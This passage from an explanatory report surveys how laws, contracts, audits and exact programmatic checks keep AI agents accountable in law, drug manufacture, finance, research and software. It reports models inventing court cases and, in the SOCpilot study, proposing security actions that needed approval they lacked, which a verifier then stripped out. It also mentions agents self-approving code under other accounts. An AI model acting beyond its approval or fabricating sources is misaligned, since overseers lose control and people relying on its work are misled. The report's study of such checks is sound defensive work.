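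The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes another option under consideration, a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Together, these measures would supply all four conditions. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. This is sensible, because a company that expects a heavy fine for every incident it reports has a reason not to look for incidents.

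### Liability

An ordinary company's agent may fall outside all of these laws, but the company is still responsible for what the agent does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which contradicted the governing policy on another page of the airline's website. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer about 800 Canadian dollars.

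In the invoice example, if the agent sends 48,000 euros to a fraudster's account, the company will usually still owe the vendor 48,000 euros. The risk of paying twice gives the company a reason to check the account number, even though no AI law requires it to.

Liability law can also give companies a reason to keep good records. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company whose staff or agents pay bribes on its behalf can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An Australian offence of failing to prevent harm by AI could work similarly, with logs and test results as evidence of reasonable steps. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. If a manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume that the product was defective. The directive compensates individuals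 for injury and for damage to their property or data, so it would not help a company whose agent paid the wrong account.

Liability works only if someone discovers the harm, proves its cause and decides that a claim is worth the expense. A vendor will notice a missing payment of 48,000 euros, but few people would sue over an agent that read their files and did nothing with them.

### Procurement terms

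A contract can supply all four conditions without waiting for a legislature. It can also give the deployer access to logs held by its supplier, which Article 26 does not, since it covers only logs under the deployer's control. A company buying an agent to pay its invoices could ask for these terms:

- The supplier logs every payment the agent proposes, including those the monitor blocks, and sends the company a copy every day.
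- The supplier keeps its own copy for as long as the company has to keep its accounts.
- The supplier reports any unauthorised action within 72 hours of discovering it, to a named person and not to a general inbox.
- An auditor chosen by the company may test the agent with false invoices.
- If the supplier breaks these terms, the company can withhold fees or end the contract.

Large customers and governments can insist on such terms, but a small company often has to accept the supplier's standard contract, which may limit damages to the fees paid. If the fees are 5,000 euros a year, that limit covers barely a tenth of the payment in the example. The company then has to keep its own log and run its own monitor, or choose another supplier.

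### Insurance

An insurer can ask a company for evidence of its controls before covering it, and can refuse to pay if the answers were false. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel International Control Services' cyber policy after a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but Travelers found that the company's servers lacked it. International Control Services agreed to the cancellation. An insurer could treat a false statement about an agent's payment checks the same way.

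For now, insurance is probably a weaker force than liability or contracts. Insurers set prices from past losses, and they have few years of data on agents. In 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies. An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the company, which may encourage caution, but the insurer then has no reason to inspect the company's controls. Under full cover, the company bears none of the loss and so has less reason to prevent it.

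### Do audits reward paperwork?

Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations under audit learn to produce what auditors can check, which may have little to do with how well they work. Illinois's audits are open to this objection because they measure a developer against a framework it wrote itself, and a developer that promises little can comply easily.

Auditors can also accept bad evidence. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after 1.9 billion euros in its accounts turned out to be missing. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. An auditor who accepts an agent's own report that it made a payment would make the same mistake.

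An auditor can test the system as well as read documents, so the objection holds only for audits that do nothing but read documents. For the invoice agent, the auditor could submit a false invoice to see whether the monitor blocks account B, and a legitimate one to see whether it goes through. The auditor could then choose 60 payments at random from the bank's statement and try to trace each to a valid approval. If 5% of all payments lacked a valid approval, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the auditor, not the company, chooses the payments.

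Who picks and pays the auditor also matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and measuring smoke is simpler than auditing an AI developer. But it is good evidence that audits can change what companies do as well as what gets reported. SB 315 bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, but unlike in the Gujarat experiment, the developer still hires them.

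## Where these requirements matter in professional work

Lawyers, drug makers, accountants, researchers and software developers had rules about sources and records long before they used AI agents. In most of these fields, a named person or company is responsible for the work and can lose money or a licence if it is wrong. An agent can't lose either, so whoever uses it remains responsible. But an agent can produce far more work than one person can check, and that person may still have to sign off on all of it.

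### Legal filings

A court filing must rest on current law, meaning statutes and earlier decisions that bind the court or carry weight with it. In US federal courts, Rule 11 requires whoever signs a filing to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. Judge Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) restates that lawyers must, at a minimum, read the cases they cite and confirm that those cases exist and are valid.

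Language models can invent court cases, with plausible names and page numbers. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which someone only alleged it. On 10 October 2026, the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. In mid-May, the full list had 1,455. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587.

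The list includes only errors that courts noticed, so it can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors. The recent trend is also unclear. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The drop may be real, but counts for recent quarters often start low because decisions take time to find. Yearly totals are still rising. US cases involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. A separate Canadian database had 104 decisions for 2025 and 146 for January to late September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

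Paid specialist legal tools can also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% even in research tools that retrieve real documents. Newer versions may do better. The same page mentions a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately.

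### A lawyer who checked AI with AI

The Flycatcher case began as an ordinary trademark dispute. In June 2025, Steven Feldman, the lawyer for a defendant called Affable, filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. Two days later, a lawyer for another defendant emailed him a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman did not, so the other lawyer told the court.

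Feldman's written explanation to the judge contained a quotation that he attributed to a real decision but that came from an article about it. In August, while the judge was still considering sanctions, he submitted another brief with another false citation. Under oath, he said he had put the first brief through three rounds of review by AI programs and admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself before filing it.

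On 5 February 2026, Failla entered default judgment against Affable because of its lawyer's conduct, without deciding the merits of its defence. Affable's remedy is presumably to sue the lawyer for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes. In October, the judge also awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the errors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

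Most courts impose far milder penalties. Vaquill found professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, and when there was a payment, the median was $3,000. In Canada, where most of the people involved had no lawyer, 77% of cases ended in a warning or no recorded sanction.

### Cases that exist and cases that are still good law

The citation in Feldman's August brief shows what a program can catch. He meant to cite a New York decision, *Himmelstein v. Matthew Bender*, about section 349 of a state consumer law. The brief instead cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast". When challenged, he produced a search result for a real case with almost the same name but a different citation. A US case citation gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page, so a program can look up all three:

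| Citation | What is printed there | Does the name match? | Does it discuss section 349? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 908 F.3d 49, from the brief | *United States v. Camara*, a criminal appeal | No | The check has already failed |
| 931 F. Supp. 2d 48, from the search result | *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, about credit reporting | Yes | No |
| 37 N.Y.3d 169, the intended case | *Himmelstein v. Matthew Bender* | Yes | Yes |

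The first check needs only a database of cases, and the non-profit Free Law Project offers a free lookup. A word search catches the second citation and can also test whether quoted words appear in the opinion. A company could run these checks on every filing and refuse to submit one that fails.

These checks would catch the most common errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53% and false quotations 20%. Another 26% were real cases that the filing described wrongly, which a lookup will not catch.

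Fixing what a program can detect may also leave the real error in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

A case can also be real and support the lawyer's claim but no longer be good law. On Friday 28 June 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required courts to defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A brief drafted on Thursday and filed on Monday could have cited *Chevron* accurately but relied on overruled law. The case's status should therefore be checked at the time of filing, as an approval should be checked just before a payment.

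Lawyers use citators, services that track how later decisions have treated a case. A program can query one, but the answer may be wrong. The librarian Paul Hellyer (2018) examined 357 cases of apparent negative treatment and found that the two leading citators, Shepard's and KeyCite, each missed or mislabelled about a third. Even when a warning flag is correct, whether a lawyer may still cite the case depends on the purpose. For example, when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, it left in place the earlier decisions that had relied on it, including *Chevron*'s own result on air pollution.

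### Medicine and drug manufacture

A drug factory keeps a record of every batch it makes. The approved production instructions and the original measurements are the governing sources, and the batch record has to agree with both. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in its 2018 guidance on data integrity that records must be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original or a true copy, and accurate.

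Suppose a scale shows 12.4 kilograms at two in the afternoon. An agent stores the reading and enters it in the batch record at five, using an operator's login. The number is right, but the entry is not contemporaneous, and it names someone who did not make it. The FDA's rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, also require a computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of every entry, change and deletion, and a correction must not hide the earlier value. An electronic signature belongs to one individual, so an agent should have its own account and leave the signing to a person.

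Failing to meet these requirements can have severe consequences even if nobody is hurt. Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if the factory did not follow good manufacturing practice, even when tests find nothing wrong with the drug. A drug therefore needs good provenance to be sold legally. In 2013, the US subsidiary of the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million.

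In the United States, the factory's quality unit checks the records and approves or rejects each batch. In the EU, a "qualified person" checks them and certifies each batch before sale. Inspectors can then examine the records in either case.

A program can already check whether the agent used the current version of the instructions, whether the entry's time matches the instrument's log, whether a measurement is within limits, and whether the required people signed in the right order. It is much harder to decide whether an unexpected event, such as a brief rise in temperature, affected the batch's quality, and the quality unit has to investigate that.

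In July 2025, European regulators published a draft of Annex 22 to the EU's guide on good manufacturing practice. For AI uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. This would exclude generative AI and large language models from these uses, but they could assist with less critical tasks, such as drafting a training document, if a qualified person takes responsibility for the output. The draft would also require companies to test a model on data kept separate from its training data and to show that it performs at least as well as the process it replaces.

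The FDA's approach is more flexible. Its draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question and the model's exact role. It then assesses the risk based on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model uses images to judge how full each vial is. If the factory also measures the volume of sample vials before releasing a batch, the model has less influence, so the company needs less evidence that the model is reliable. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development, one of which is that companies should document where their data came from and how they processed it.

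Doctors face a similar problem when software drafts their consultation notes. A program can compare the drug and dose in a note with the prescription, but if the note records a knee examination that never happened, only the doctor or the patient is likely to notice.

### Finance and accounting

The invoice example comes from accounting, where exact checks are already routine. Software compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, looks for duplicates, and applies approval limits. The ledger must then match the bank statement. Companies also separate duties, so that whoever adds a vendor to the register can't approve payments to that vendor. An agent can undo this separation unnoticed if it holds the credentials for both jobs. A program can detect this by listing each account's permissions, and should treat several agents under one person's control as a single account.

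External auditors check the result. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of listed companies in the United States, requires audit evidence to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. Evidence from an independent source, such as a bank, is generally more reliable than evidence that comes only from the company.

A bank statement that passes through an agent is no longer independent evidence, because the agent may have changed it by mistake. When a company gives its auditors electronic information from an outside source, the PCAOB requires them to test whether the company has modified it or to test the company's controls over it. This requirement applies to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. A digest computed by the bank would let auditors detect any change to the statement, but many banks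 do not supply one.

Auditors must keep their working papers for seven years. The papers must be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. If an agent tested 200 invoices, the papers should identify the invoices and the evidence for each, rather than just state "200 invoices tested, no exceptions".

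Regulators have begun to address agents directly. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that long chains of steps can make their results hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems, where to involve a person, how to record what agents do, and how to restrict their actions. These are suggestions, but FINRA also pointed out that its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

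Brokers must keep their business communications. In September 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined 16 Wall Street firms a combined $1.1 billion because staff had discussed business on personal phones and the firms had not kept the messages. The regulator did not have to show that any client had lost money. A firm risks the same penalty if its agent negotiates with clients through a channel that the firm does not archive.

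Programs are weakest at checking estimates and whether evidence is sufficient. Whether a customer will pay a debt of 200,000 euros depends on that customer's prospects, which no register contains. No fixed number of documents is always sufficient evidence, because the number needed depends on the risk of error and on how good each document is.

### Research

Scientific papers have to rest on published work that exists and on data that their authors can account for. Invented references now appear even in papers accepted by leading conferences. In January 2026, the company GPTZero reported that it had scanned 4,841 peer-reviewed papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and found more than 100 invented citations in about 50 of them. GPTZero sells software for detecting such errors, so its report calls for some caution, but others can easily confirm that a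 reference is invented. The conference's organisers replied, fairly, that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, but it does suggest that nobody read the cited work.

The rules mostly hold authors responsible. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, holds that an AI system can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Authors must disclose their use of AI and make sure citations are correct. ICLR, another machine learning conference, announced for 2026 that it could reject papers without review if authors had not disclosed heavy use of language models, and that authors are responsible for any false statements the models produce. A researcher who breaks these rules risks a rejected or retracted paper and a damaged reputation.

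Most published papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier registered with details such as the title and authors. A program can look up each DOI and compare the registered details with the reference. This check will sometimes block a correct reference, for example when a paper's title changed between the preprint and the journal version.

Journals can retract papers, much as courts can overrule earlier decisions, but retracted papers remain easy to find. Jodi Schneider and three colleagues (2020) studied a clinical trial retracted for falsified data. Of 112 later papers that cited it, 107 did not mention the retraction. The DOI registry Crossref now publishes data on retractions, so a program can flag a retracted source. An author may still cite one legitimately, for instance in a study of scientific fraud.

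In data analysis, the path from the raw observations to the published number must be consistent. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth was much lower in countries with public debt above 90% of national income. Three other economists later obtained the spreadsheet and found several problems, including a formula that left out five of the 20 countries. Correcting all the problems raised average growth in the high-debt group from −0.1% to 2.2%. A program can now recompute a result from the stored data and code and list which rows contributed to it. This could have shown that five countries were missing, but not whether there was a good reason to leave them out.

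Recomputing a result does not help if the data are false. In June 2020, *The Lancet* retracted a study of a supposed Covid-19 treatment because the company Surgisphere would not let independent reviewers examine the hospital records it claimed to have. The journal then began requiring more than one author to have directly accessed and verified the data. An agent that analyses the file should not count as one of these authors, because access to the file is not enough to establish whether the patients existed.

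### Software

When a company installs a program, it usually receives the finished file and not the source code that people reviewed, so the file may contain something they never saw. In 2020, the software company SolarWinds discovered that attackers had planted malware in the system it used to build its products. The malware replaced a source file during the build, so the code in the company's repository looked clean. SolarWinds signed the result with its own key, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The signature correctly identified the publisher but did not show what had gone into the file.

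SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an open standard for filling that gap. A build produces a statement of provenance, which records the digest of the finished file, the system that built it, the source code and the build instructions. The standard has three levels for builds:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
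| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the file or its provenance after the build |
| 3 | Builds run in isolation, and build steps cannot reach the signing key | Interference by another build or a dishonest developer |

Suppose a customer will install an accounting program only if it came from a particular repository. The customer's software checks the signature, computes the digest of the file, and compares the digest, the builder and the repository with what it expects:

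```
file digest         =  digest in the provenance
builder             ∈  builders the customer trusts
source repository   =  the expected repository
```

All three tests are exact, so a package manager can reject the file without human review. But an attacker who controls the build service can still produce false provenance, and if a developer adds harmful code to the right repository, every test will pass.

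Agents make that last gap more important because they can write a lot of code that looks reasonable. Version 1.2 of SLSA, released in November 2025, added levels for source code, the highest of which requires two trusted people to review each change. In a badly configured repository, an agent could meet this requirement by writing a change and approving it under another account. A company should therefore record which accounts belong to agents and not count their approvals.

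The Linux kernel project holds the person who submits an AI agent's code fully responsible for it. That person must review the code and, like every Linux contributor, add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit it. The project's rules for coding assistants forbid AI agents to add this line, because only a person can make that legal statement. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the tool. A program can check that both lines are present, but not that the person understood the code.

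Manufacturers are responsible for the security of commercial products in the EU, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required them to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Its main security duties apply from December 2027, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

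### SOCpilot: rules tested on 200 security incidents

Few studies have tested such requirements on records of real professional work. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 200 closed incidents from a financial organisation's security team. When such a team finds malware on a computer, it may isolate the machine, collect evidence, reset passwords or restore the machine. Some of these steps need approval because they interrupt business or destroy evidence.

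Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, read each incident and proposed a plan by choosing from five actions, none of which they could carry out. Each model handled every incident twice, once with the team's rules in the prompt and once without, which gave 800 plans. Both versions of the prompt marked which actions needed approval. A deterministic program, the verifier, then removed any action that needed approval but had none on record.

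| Model and prompt | Plans that broke a rule | Share of the analysts' actions in the plan | Share of the plan that matched the analysts, before and after the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no rules | 36% | 75.7% | 82.7% → 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rules | 87% | 76.3% | 66.7% → 92.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no rules | 54% | 81.0% | 80.7% → 97.9% |
| GPT-5.2, rules | 47% | 74.0% | 81.1% → 97.3% |

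The same rules slightly reduced violations for GPT-5.2 and more than doubled them for Claude. Barbieri and colleagues do not explain why. Naming the restricted actions in the rules may have made Claude more likely to list them. The models also had to answer with a plain list of actions, so they could not attach conditions, such as restoring a machine only if a supervisor agreed. Some of the violations may therefore have been sensible conditional suggestions that the format could not express.

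Written rules can work well with Claude. In PhantomPolicy, the test with shared office files, company rules in the prompt prevented most of the same model's violations. The effect of a written rule seems to depend heavily on the task and the wording, so a company can't assume that a prompt that worked for one process or model will work for another.

The verifier removed 466 actions and changed 56% of the plans. When run again on the corrected plans, it found nothing more to remove. No plan lost any of the actions the human analysts had taken, so task coverage, the third column of the table, stayed the same. By comparison, adding the rules to GPT-5.2's prompt reduced its coverage by seven percentage points.

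The coverage result is weaker than it looks. The verifier removed 431 restorations and 35 isolations. The analysts' records contained no restorations. The study had no approval logs, so it inferred approval for isolating a machine from the analysts' recorded tasks. All 35 removed isolations were in incidents where the analysts had not isolated the machine. The verifier therefore removed only actions the analysts had not taken, which can't reduce a score that counts only actions they took. For the same reason, the absence of violations in the analysts' own plans means little.

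The experiment is still good evidence that an exact check gives the same protection however the prompt affects the model. But the check may have drawbacks in practice, because some of the actions it removed might have been useful and an analyst might have obtained approval for them. Barbieri and colleagues also tried keeping these actions and marking them for approval. This also preserved coverage, but gave analysts more suggestions to review. Marking actions may suit a team that drafts plans for people, while removing them is safer when an agent acts by itself.

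The test covered only two approval rules. The verifier also had rules requiring isolation after certain attacks and evidence before restoration, but neither applied to any of the 800 plans. All the incidents came from one organisation.

### Which work is easiest to check

The exact checks all depend on an identifier and on a register that someone maintains:

| Work | Identifier | What a program can settle | What needs judgement |
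|---|---|---|---|
| Legal filing | Case citation | Whether the case and the quotation exist | Whether the case supports the argument and still applies |
| Drug manufacture | Batch number, user account | Who recorded what, when and under which instructions | Whether an unexpected event affected quality |
| Finance | Invoice, vendor and approval numbers | Whether the documents match and the approval covers the sum | Whether an estimate is reasonable and the evidence sufficient |
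| Research | DOI, digest of the data | Whether a source exists and the calculation gives the published number | Whether the source and the data support the conclusion |
| Software | Digest of the file, repository | Which source code the file came from | Whether the code is safe |
| Incident response | Action name, approval record | Whether someone approved the action | Whether the action suits the incident |

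Software and payments are probably the easiest to control. Machines generate their identifiers, and the check can run at the point where the action takes effect, so a failed check stops the installation or the transfer. Drug manufacture has equally detailed records, but the draft European rules would keep language models out of its critical steps.

Law and research also have good identifiers, but much of the important work is deciding whether a source supports a claim. People still fail to use the identifiers surprisingly often. A program could have looked up the citations in Feldman's brief and found all 14 invented cases within minutes, at almost no cost.

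Sufficiency is harder to judge than relevance. A person can judge relevance by reading the cited case and comparing it with the argument, but judging sufficiency requires knowing which other cases the lawyer should have found, and the filing does not identify those. Salas tried to solve this with a completeness check based on a list of required documents, but it blocked every complete packet in his first independent test. A list works for vendor payments, which always require the same four documents. For a legal argument or an audit opinion, the list would have to change with each case, and writing it would take the same expertise as doing the work.
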